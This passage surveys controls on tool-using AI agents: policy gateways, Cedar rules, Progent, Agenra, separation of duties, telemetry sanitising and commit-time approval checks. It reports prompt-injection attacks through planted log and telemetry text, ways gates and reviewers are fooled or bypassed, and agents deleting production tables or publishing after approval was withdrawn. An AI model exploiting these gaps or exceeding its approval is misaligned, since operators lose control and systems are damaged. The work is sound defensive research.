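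Many teams grant broad access once and never review it. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe three developers who had turned off their coding agents' approval prompts because the prompts slowed them down. Their machines held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted production tables. Both were temporary tables that the developers had made and meant to rebuild, so nothing was lost and the company did not treat the deletions as security incidents. But no control would have distinguished a temporary table from a critical one.

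Salomon and colleagues, who work for a security company, argue that a team should record such a lasting gap between what an agent is supposed to do (its mandate) and what it can do as a vulnerability, with an owner and a deadline, even if nothing has gone wrong. They use this single anonymised case as an illustration and don't claim to know how common such gaps are. The idea fits PocketOS well, because its exposure began when somebody saved an account token where the agent could read it, and an alarm would have had nothing suspicious to detect until the deletion.

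The proposed remedy is to give the three developers read-only access to production by default, with temporary permission to make a change and a separate check before anyone deletes a table. An alert for the deletion command would not be enough, because the same access could still allow other harmful commands. Before closing the record, the team would have to try a production deletion from each affected machine and confirm that the database refuses it or the new check stops it.

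## Checking each action against policy

In the node-drain example, the agent's role also allowed it to evict pods from node-2. If the agent mixed up the two nodes, the API server would receive a valid request from an authorised account. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) notes that access management determines who may act, not whether a particular action should run. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argue that software should check whether each tool call should run, instead of relying on broad trust granted in advance.

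### Reference monitors

Security engineers call a component that makes such decisions a reference monitor. It has to meet three requirements: it checks every attempt to use the protected resource, the programs it controls cannot alter it, and it is small enough for people to verify.

Agent software can fail to meet the first requirement because of where it places the check. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a specification in which the agent's own framework calls the policy software before each tool runs. If an attacker controls the framework, or the framework fails to make that call, nothing checks the action.

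The second requirement rules out keeping the policy in a file that the agent can edit, an easy mistake when a coding agent and its policy are on the same machine. The third rules out using a language model to check actions, because nobody can guarantee that it will refuse a forbidden request. Ordinary code that compares each request with a list of rules is better suited.

### One decision, step by step

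When an agent sends a gateway a request to evict a pod, the gateway reads the caller's identity from the credential, and the operation and its arguments from the request. It looks up the state of the cluster and checks its own log for the agent's earlier actions. It compares these facts with the rules and allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person.

Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon developed, could express a rule for the drain like this:

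```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"drain-agent",
  action == Action::"evictPod",
  resource is Pod
) when {
  resource.node == "node-1" &&
  context.nodesNotReady == 0 &&
  context.evictionsLastMinute < 2
};
```

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. If the agent confuses the nodes and tries to evict a healthy pod from node-2, the gateway blocks the eviction, although the agent's role would have allowed it. The gateway also blocks all evictions once node-3 has crashed.

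The rule can still allow harmful actions. Suppose a pod on node-1 is six hours into a data export that cannot resume if interrupted. The gateway allows the agent to evict the pod because it is on the right node, every node is ready and the agent has evicted nothing else. The export then has to start again. The rule's author could add a condition about unfinished jobs, but would first have to think of this case.

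The gateway has to look up the pod's node itself. If it relied on the node the agent reported, an agent that had confused the nodes could pass the check by repeating its mistake. Cedar doesn't keep a history, so the gateway also has to count recent evictions and pass in the number. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the gateway needs extra logic to send some requests, such as a direct deletion of a pod on node-1, to a person.

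The Open Agent Passport includes a third answer, "escalate", but its reference software does not yet implement it. The Passport rejects a call if the agent's registration is inactive, the operation is not on the agent's list, or no policy exists for that operation. It also rejects calls when the policy service is unavailable, unless the operator has configured it otherwise. This default prevents unchecked changes but can block a repair during an outage.

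Policy checks are fast. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds for a hosted policy service, excluding network latency, and Fatmi measured 2.2 milliseconds on a single workstation.

### Admission control in Kubernetes

Kubernetes can also enforce such rules during admission control, the stage that inspects the content of a change. An administrator can write simple conditions in Kubernetes itself or have the API server consult a separate program, called a webhook.

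For the node-drain agent, one admission rule could reject any edit that adds a NoExecute taint, because the taint would bypass the disruption budget. Another could reject any change that leaves a service with fewer than two copies. This second rule would have to cover both edits to the deployment's full record and the separate "scale" request sent by the standard scaling command, which is the most common way to change the number of copies.

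Admission control is hard to bypass because it is part of the target system. But an eviction request contains the pod's name and not its node's, so a built-in condition cannot enforce the "node-1 only" part of the Cedar rule. A webhook can look up the node and keep a history of earlier requests. If the webhook stops responding, Kubernetes either refuses the changes the webhook covers or lets them through unchecked, depending on how the administrator configured it. Admission control doesn't check reads, so it can't stop an agent from reading stored secrets.

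### Progent: checking for added privilege

A fixed rule for draining node-1 is useless for the agent's next task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing policy languages, including Cedar, do not suit agents whose needs change as they work. The Cedar rule above shows that such languages can describe an agent's task well enough. Progent adds a safe way to revise the rule when the task changes, which these languages lack.

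A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool depending on their arguments. Progent checks the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it returns an error explaining the refusal so the agent can try something else. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have written. As the agent works, the model proposes updates to the policy.

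Applied to the node drain, this could work as follows:

1. The first policy allows the agent to list the pods on node-1 and to evict any pod.
2. The agent lists the pods and finds two, web-1 and cache-4. The model proposes allowing evictions of those two only.
3. The agent reads a log containing a planted instruction to evict web-2. The instruction fools the model, which proposes adding web-2 to the policy.

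Progent treats the last two updates differently. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* is a narrowing if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Progent tests this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. It finds none in step 2, so Progent applies the update automatically. In step 3 it finds the eviction of web-2, and the update needs approval. Only 6% of updates needed approval in the tests.

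Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants handle email, banking, travel and workplace messages while encountering planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks.

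The solver contributed little to these results. In the main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the solver's warnings had no effect. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which by itself reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to 0%.

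*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which predates Progent's May 2026 revision, objects that a malicious tool result could persuade the updating model to relax the rules. The solver requires a person to approve such a change, but this doesn't help if the person approves it. Progent's rules also check only a tool's name and arguments. They cannot directly require node-3 to be healthy, so an infrastructure operator would need another check for that.

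### Agenra: rules that depend on earlier actions

Whether a call is safe can depend on what came before it. Deleting a disk may be fine once, after a successful backup, if the disk's name came from a list of test disks. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language for such conditions. In its main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice once. The monitor allows this only if the text came from an approved redaction tool, the address came from a designated directory and the agent has not already tried to send the message.

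The agent can't satisfy these conditions by describing the text as redacted. Each tool result gets an identifier, which the monitor uses to retrieve the stored value and check which call produced it. Agenra refuses a call if no permission covers it or a rule explicitly forbids it, and pauses the call if a permission depends on an unmet requirement. It then checks the values' origins and any rules about earlier calls.

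If the call passes, Agenra counts it against the agent's quota before running the tool, and still counts it if the tool fails. This is sensible for infrastructure, where a request can time out after the target has carried it out.

Quotas make policies surprisingly hard to edit. Suppose an agent may delete disks A and B once each, under two permissions that Agenra tries in order:

1. Delete B once.
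2. Delete A once.

An administrator widens the first permission to cover either disk. If the agent then deletes A first, Agenra counts the deletion against that permission, and no permission remains for B. The wider permission therefore stops the agent from finishing the intended task and lets it delete A twice, which was not intended.

Agenra includes a checker that looks for policy edits that break existing tasks. On 51 edits that its designers wrote, the checker approved all 21 that preserved the permitted tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. Computer-checked proofs support its method but do not cover the Python code that translates policies and runs tools. An edit can pass the checker and still be unsafe. For example, raising Alice's quota to two messages preserves every old task but also permits a second message that the original policy prohibited.

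Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues also tested live agents. Planted instructions made an unguarded agent running the Qwen model send the private report in 15 of 20 runs, and one running Hermes in 1 of 20. With either Agenra or a simpler guard that the researchers wrote by hand, neither agent sent it. Both agents had completed their real task in all five runs without an attack, but under attack Qwen completed it in only 5 of 20 runs and Hermes in 10 of 20, with or without a guard. A guard might likewise stop an infrastructure agent from doing damage, but the agent might still fail to fix the outage.

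In tests on GitHub tasks with newer Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials don't measure how much Agenra helps.

### What separation of duties costs

Separation of duties is an old accounting rule that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies it to agents by dividing the work into four roles. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks for approval. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, after checking the approval again. An auditor regularly reviews the log.

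Jing tested the design on a Windows computer with 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults. Eight configurations add protections roughly step by step. The main results cover six of them:

| Configuration | Normal tasks completed | Openly dangerous operations permitted | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
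|---|---|---|---|
| B0: direct execution | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |
| B2: gate that checks the command's text | 100% | 31.1% | 43.6% |
| B4: structured requests only | 100% | Not reported | 22.2% |
| B5: all four roles | 100% | 29.7% | 30.8% |
| B6: B5 plus a check that the file has not changed | 100% | 29.7% | 30.8% |
| B7: B6 plus an operating-system sandbox | 88.9% | 23.0% | 7.7% |

B4's attack rate covers only 18 attacks, compared with 117 for the others, because most attacks were text commands that B4 does not accept. The table counts an operation as permitted even if the gate asked for approval, since Jing assumes an agent might approve its own request. Fewer attacks would succeed if an attentive person answered these requests.

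The gate alone more than halved the success rate of disguised attacks without blocking any normal tasks. B6's file check made no difference to those attacks, but it raised the block rate for attacks on the approval process from 61.3% to 90.3%. The sandbox, which restricts what a running program can touch, cut the success rate of disguised attacks from 30.8% to 7.7%. It was also the only defense that blocked normal tasks, stopping 6 of 54, mainly because the gate allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox did not. An operator could recover some of those tasks by making the gate and the sandbox allow the same folders.

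B7's figures are partly estimates. Jing used a model to predict the sandbox's behaviour, and the model first predicted that it would block 11 normal tasks. A case-by-case review found that the real sandbox would have allowed five of them, which raised the completion rate from 79.6% to 88.9%. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 (7.6%) had an effect, close to the predicted 7.7%. But these were not the five attacks the model had predicted would succeed, so the close match is partly luck. One of the attacks that had an effect deleted a file outside the permitted area because the file was on a different disk volume.

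The tests also exposed weaknesses in the monitor. When Jing turned off the sandbox for comparison, two attacks reached the live system through a network share and deleted a protected file. An alarm detected the change, and Jing restored the file. The software had only 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, but it had four defects that nobody noticed in design review. One made the gate refuse valid requests, which looked like strictness. Another lost up to 31% of log entries when eight programs wrote at once, a serious problem for any rule that depends on an agent's earlier actions.

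For comparison, Jing gave three models a written instruction to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. By the same measure, 89.8% of disguised attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, 94.9% against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 100% against GPT-6 Astra. The models were tested on a smaller sample of cases, and GPT-6 Astra's figure includes attacks where it did ask for approval. Even so, the instruction clearly could not replace a gate. The models often changed their answers when given the same case five times.

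### Misleading telemetry

An operations agent depends on telemetry, the logs and measurements a system produces as it runs, and outsiders can plant text in it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, found that attackers can cause errors that leave a plausible but false explanation in the telemetry. An agent looking for the cause of the errors may accept that explanation and apply the fix it suggests, damaging the system.

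An agent misled in this way can give a clear and sincere reason for its action, supported by real log entries. A policy check that considered this reason would be relying on the attacker's text. Even without an attack, a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, as Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The check should therefore use the requested operation and facts that the gateway obtains itself.

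Outsiders can sometimes manipulate the facts that a policy checks. If a rule allows an agent to roll back a release whenever the error rate exceeds 5%, anyone who can cause enough errors can satisfy the condition. The number of ready nodes is harder for an outsider to influence, so it is a safer basis for a permission.

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which cleans telemetry before the agent reads it. Telemetry mostly has a regular structure, and user-written text plays only a small part in diagnosing faults, so AIOpsShield can neutralise that text without losing much. In their experiments, it reliably blocked telemetry attacks and did not affect the agents' normal performance. Support tickets and documentation would be harder to clean this way because the agent needs their free text. Operators who use AIOpsShield also still need the policy check, because an agent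 can misdiagnose a fault even when nobody has tampered with its input.

### Who writes the rules

Every design in this section depends on someone writing good rules. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent may have only a sentence from its user to go on. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on one issue in a software tracker. It needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to comment, but it has already read text from strangers that could influence a revised policy.

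Many teams have already written security rules for their agents, but only in the agents' instruction files. In research that Shah and Kathrotia cite, 84–96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the surrounding software. Without that control, a rule such as "never delete production data" works only if the model obeys it. Moving these rules into a gateway or admission control would be a good start, and teams can do it without predicting the agent's next task.

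A model can help draft the rest. Progent's results suggest that a model can write a useful policy for a clear request if it does so before reading untrusted text. Open-ended infrastructure work, such as fixing a slow website, is harder. If the first policy allows only reading, somebody has to approve expanding it for each repair. Progent's figure of 6% probably understates how often an operations team would have to approve expansions, because it comes from office and personal tasks.

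For recurring jobs, engineers could write the rule once and leave only the target blank. A person would fill in the target, such as "node-1", and the model would not draft any permissions. An organisation can also set fixed limits that take priority over the rules for each task. In Progent, a task's policy cannot allow anything that these limits forbid.

A badly drafted rule can block repairs if it is too strict or provide little protection if it is too loose. Uchibeke, who founded the company behind the Open Agent Passport, ran a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers. Under a loose policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. The policy software allowed 581 of the 586 transfer requests it received. Most of the unsuccessful attempts failed because the model declined to request a transfer.

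None of the 879 attempts succeeded under the strictest policy. However, Uchibeke describes that policy as granting no capabilities and setting a spending limit of $0, so it would presumably have blocked legitimate transfers too. The contest shows that the software enforces its rules even when attackers have persuaded the model, but not that a policy allowing legitimate transfers would also have stopped the attackers.

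A policy can also look complete but omit an important rule. The first version of Agenra's policy for Alice's report required the text to be public but did not require it to come from the redaction tool. When the designers replayed calls recorded in the agent trials, this version accepted five messages it should have rejected. After they added the missing rule, Agenra rejected all five and still allowed every legitimate order of steps. Replaying an agent's past calls against a draft policy is an easy way to find such gaps, but it can reveal only mistakes that resemble something an agent has already tried.

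### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Suppose a rule lets an agent remove up to ten copies of a service per call. Nine permitted calls would take the service from 100 copies to ten. The Open Agent Passport evaluates each call separately, so it would allow all nine, though Uchibeke plans to add rules that track totals over time. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of two main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

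Counting helps when the steps are alike. A gateway could refuse to let the service fall below 80 copies, or limit how many copies an agent may remove in an hour. If several agents share the service, the hourly limit has to cover their combined removals. Otherwise, they could shut the service down while each stays within its own quota.

Combinations of different kinds of steps are harder to limit. He and Yu give the example of an incident in which several steps, including a firewall change and a log export, together cause harm. Agenra could forbid the export after the firewall change, but someone would have to foresee the danger and write the rule.

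Software can look for dangerous combinations in advance by trying every sequence of calls in a model of the system, but the search time grows quickly with sequence length. For the agent that sends Alice's report, which has six tools, Agenra took 0.8 seconds to search every sequence of up to six events and 154 seconds for up to eight. The SREGym agents typically ran 19–28 read-only commands before first attempting a repair. An operator could leave most of those commands out of the search, but would still need to keep the set of permitted changes small for the search to finish.

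## Approval, and making sure the approved action is the one executed

When a policy gateway refers a request to a person, the person nearly always approves it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove careless review, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, inside the company. Of these, 720 would have needed a person's approval, and an automated reviewer approved 713 of them. The value of human approval depends on how many of the few bad requests people catch.

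### How often people catch a bad request

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue".

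Under the earlier cost model's assumption that a reviewer catches half of all harmful proposals, review was worth a delay costing up to $10,000. That limit falls to $2,720 if the reviewer catches 13.6%, and to $1,000 at 5%. If an outage costs $1,000 a minute, review by someone as tired as the testers were late in a session justifies a delay of at most one minute.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. An engineer responsible for a real database might read more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual prompts with an automated check. But other evidence is consistent with fatigue. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they do read some requests, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because it is dangerous.

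People did better in two smaller studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed those seven 40.3% of the time. Some were mild, such as phoning an airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed. But 12 of the 34 also let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

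In the second study, by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, people refused 45% of unsafe requests even with a bare prompt. Bad requests made up 39% of requests in Yan's study and half in the second study, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. People probably look harder when they keep finding problems. Infrastructure work is closer to Anthropic's test, with long runs of routine requests and an occasional dangerous one.

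Standing approvals reduce the number of prompts. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a Codex user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, and many of those rules effectively allowed any command.

Yan tested a more careful version, in which some participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when the agent was about to act. They then approved 66.8% of the out-of-task requests they were asked about. Overall, this design blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than asking about every action. The reason isn't clear from Yan's data, but people who have just written rules may assume they have already dealt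 with the risky cases.

Automated reviewers did much better in the companies' own tests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both approvals would have blocked 943. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overreached. But these reviewers are models too, and Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead their own into approving commands. They don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

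Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Reviewing only those changes would reduce fatigue, but even the least tired testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. The prompts therefore also have to make the danger easier to see.

### What a request has to show

Most prompts show a command and leave the reviewer to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and attributed 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of these, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

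A complete description of one action can still hide a violation of the user's instructions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only the file's history reveals the violation.

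Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
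| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further. The estimated gain over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 19.7. The statement made no difference in cases that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. The statement must also be correct, and in a separate test the software that tracks files' histories missed about 13 of 120 violations. A reviewer would have received no warning of those.

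Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the user's original restriction, showing the exact action, stating its combined effect and linking each claim to evidence. An approval prompt for deleting a pod from node-1 could quote the instruction to keep two copies running, name the pod and the cluster, and say "Node-3 is down. This deletion will leave one copy." *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests adding whether the action is recoverable. The statement about node-3 should come from the cluster, because an agent that overlooked the crash would also leave it out of the prompt.

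### The authorization–execution gap

A person can read a good approval prompt, make the right decision and still get a different action. *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) defines this gap as the difference between what a person means to authorise and what the agent does. The paper traces it to incomplete instructions, outside text that redirects the work, and restrictions that get lost as work passes between steps or agents.

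In one example, Alice asks for an economy flight from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. One agent chooses an 8:00 flight. A second picks an economy ticket listed at $235. A third adds $28 in taxes and seat fees and checks only that a seat is available and the payment works. Alice pays $263, although each agent did its part acceptably.

Asking Alice to approve the final purchase would narrow the gap, but the gap could reopen before the purchase went through. Similarly, suppose an infrastructure engineer approves removing one copy of a service, the pod web-1 on node-1.

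- *The request changes.* The agent sends the approval with a request to delete web-2, or the prompt showed only part of the command.
- *The facts or the approval change.* Node-3 crashes, or the engineer withdraws the approval, before the deletion takes effect.
- *The approval works twice.* Two gateways accept it at the same moment, or the agent repeats the request after a timeout. If the approval covered "one copy" without naming a pod, the service could lose two.

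The remedies for these failures compare the action with a recorded approval. They can't detect an approval that differs from what the engineer meant, so an action approved by mistake will still be executed.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two Cursor and two Claude Code, and all the flaws have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. Cursor's installation dialog, for instance, hid some of a command's arguments. In the other five, an approval still applied after a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw would run a script the user had approved even if someone had since rewritten it.

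These advisories show that such failures occur in real products, but not how often, because most come from one product and Santos-Grueiro chose only advisories of this kind. LangChain's approval component and the OpenHands development kit, both from widely used agent frameworks, leave room for the same problem because they run an approved call without rechecking the approval policy or the state of the target. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties the approval to a fingerprint of the call's arguments, which catches an altered request but not a node that crashed after the approval.

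### Checking the approval at the moment of commit

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which requires a change to have one complete and current justification when it takes effect. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What must be true at commit | In the node drain |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact change | The engineer has not withdrawn approval to evict web-1 |
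| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | All three nodes are ready |
| Dependencies | The steps that must come first have finished | The replacement for the last evicted pod is running |
| Binding | The request matches the approved change | The operation, pod and settings are the same |
| Eligibility | This run of the work may still proceed | Nobody has cancelled the maintenance job |

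Let *c* be the exact change and *σ* the current state of the systems that own these facts. A justification *J* consists of a grant *g*, premises *P*, dependencies *O*, a binding *b* and eligibility *e*. It is valid when

Valid(*σ*, *c*, *J*) = Shape(*J*) ∧ Trusted(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*).

The symbol ∧ means "and". The last five conditions correspond to the rows of the table, and the system checks them against *σ*. *Shape* requires exactly one claim for each kind of evidence that the policy calls for. *Trusted* requires each claim to come from a service entitled to make it, so the agent can't vouch for itself. *Coherent* requires every claim to belong to the same justification. A policy may omit premises, dependencies or eligibility, but it must require a grant and a binding.

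There may be several justifications for the same change, for example because two engineers approved it. If *C* is the set of them, the change may go ahead when

∃ *J* ∈ *C* such that Valid(*σ*, *c*, *J*),

or in words, when at least one justification in the set is valid. If one engineer withdraws approval, the other's can still suffice.

Coherence matters when two approvals overlap. Suppose a manager approves a change to a support ticket at version 7 (approval 3). Somebody then edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. A second manager approves the change at version 8 (approval 4) and then withdraws that approval, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

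| | Is the approval live? | Does it match the current ticket? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it was for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, the manager withdrew it | Yes, it was for version 8 |

A system that checks the columns separately will find a live approval in the first row and a current version in the second. Both are genuine, but no live approval covers the current version. The manager behind approval 3 never saw version 8, and the manager who did see it changed their mind. Commit-time authorization rejects the combination because it requires one row with "yes" in both columns. Santos-Grueiro produced this failure only in constructed tests, and none of the 17 advisories involves it.

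The target must check the approval and make the change in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Otherwise, the engineer can withdraw approval after the check but before the write. Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, collects signed claims from the services that own the facts and selects one complete justification. The target then checks again as it writes.

Making sure the approved action is the one executed is harder when one service stores approvals and another stores the resource, because neither can lock the other's records. The approval service instead issues a single-use permit for the exact change, which expires quickly. The service that stores the resource uses up the permit as part of the write. If the engineer withdraws approval after the permit is issued, it still works until it expires. A shorter expiry time reduces this risk but blocks more legitimate changes. In one test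 with 16 simultaneous requests for different targets, about 96% finished within a limit of 100 milliseconds and nearly all within 300.

CommitGate adds little delay compared with software that makes the same checks directly. It added 0.17–0.63 milliseconds to the initial check and, on average, less than a millisecond to the whole process of checking, issuing a permit and writing, which took 47–57 milliseconds.

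Santos-Grueiro also proved by computer that, in a mathematical model of the design, no change takes effect without a valid justification. The proof assumes that every write passes through the protected target and that the policy names every fact that matters.

### Whether agents notice that approval has gone

A careful agent might make some of these checks unnecessary by stopping when its approval lapses. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks involving changes to local services. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent started, the software withdrew the approval or changed a condition. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice and others had a tool for checking the status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change.

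| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's API refused some of the requests as possible cyber misuse.

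The "no signal" column overstates how careless the agents were, because in 22 of the 36 runs they had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, they could have discovered it with their ordinary reading tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorised change in eight, Sonnet in nine and Gemma in 13.

A notice nearly eliminated the problem for the three strongest models. Qwen still failed 15 times when notices were sent, 12 of them because it had sent the change along with its preparatory request, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12. Operators who can send notices should therefore do so rather than rely on agents to check the status.

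Even an agent that always checks for approval can't respond if the approval is withdrawn after its last check. In tests with LangChain, the model proposed a change, the software altered the ticket or its approval, and LangChain then ran the proposed call without returning to the model. All 28 of these writes took effect without authority, whereas all 28 were refused with CommitGate in place.

Santos-Grueiro ran a more realistic test with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The agents fixed old bugs in a software library, tested their fixes and published them. In some runs, after the agent had read the owner's approval to publish to production, the owner withdrew it without telling the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each made four attempts under this condition without protection. In all 12 attempts, the agent published to production anyway, and the code passed its tests.

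CommitGate blocked all 12 publications whose approval had been withdrawn and allowed all 12 that still had approval. Without it, the 12 publications with withdrawn approval went through. That difference was inevitable, because only the version of the publishing service with CommitGate checked approvals. After a refusal, the agents published to a staging area in 11 runs, as their instructions permitted, and stopped in the other. The more informative finding is that these agents rarely got stuck or looked for a way around a refusal.

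Ordinary scores would not show whether an agent still had approval when it acted. On three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, agents made 13 changes after the customer had withdrawn approval, and the official scorer gave every one full credit because it compares only the final database with the expected one.

Checking at commit also blocks some changes that a person would have accepted. When an approval was tied to a version of the whole record, an edit to a field the agent had never read invalidated it. Agents can also invalidate their own approvals. All five models sent two approved writes to one ticket together, and the first write changed the version that the second relied on, so the protected system refused the second and the agent had to ask for approval again. An operator can reduce these refusals by tying each approval only to the facts that matter, but choosing those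 facts takes work.

### Using an approval once

An approval can still be current and match the request exactly after the agent has already used it. He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, describe a system that works much like their execution broker. A trusted service signs a grant for one exact request, and a gateway outside the agent carries it out. For draining node-1, the grant names the node and the expected version of its record. Each grant draws on a separate allowance that works once:

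1. After confirming that the request matches the grant, the gateway marks the allowance as used in a store that all gateways share. If two gateways try at once, only one succeeds.
2. The gateway obtains a credential for the target, checks that the policy still permits the action and sends the request.
3. It records the target's answer, or "unknown" if no reliable answer arrives.

If the trusted service has to replace an unused grant, the replacement uses the same allowance, so it doesn't permit the action a second time. The gateway marks the allowance as used before it contacts the target, because the opposite order could let the action run twice. If the gateway crashes between those steps, the approval is used up without the action having run, and somebody may have to approve the drain again.

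A lost response creates the same uncertainty without a crash. Suppose a gateway asks a cloud to remove one copy of a service and the connection times out. The request may never have arrived, or the cloud may have removed the copy but its reply was lost. An agent that assumes failure will probably try again. If the first request succeeded, the retry can remove a second copy. Repeating a request to "set the number of copies to three" would do no further harm.

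When a response is lost, KedgeFlow therefore treats the outcome as unknown rather than failed, and the allowance stays used. To determine the outcome, an operator needs evidence from the target about that particular attempt. Counting the remaining copies isn't enough, because another agent or an engineer could have removed one, or a delayed request could still arrive. If the target keeps no suitable record, the outcome may stay unknown.

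He and Yu tested the allowances by having either 32 or 128 clients try to use each one at the same time. Exactly one client succeeded for each of the 82 allowances, across 6,560 attempts in total. That test sent no requests to a target. In another test, 32 simultaneous calls through the gateway produced one change. When the target made a change but returned an error, the gateway recorded "unknown" and refused a second attempt, even though the agent had given the request a new identifier.

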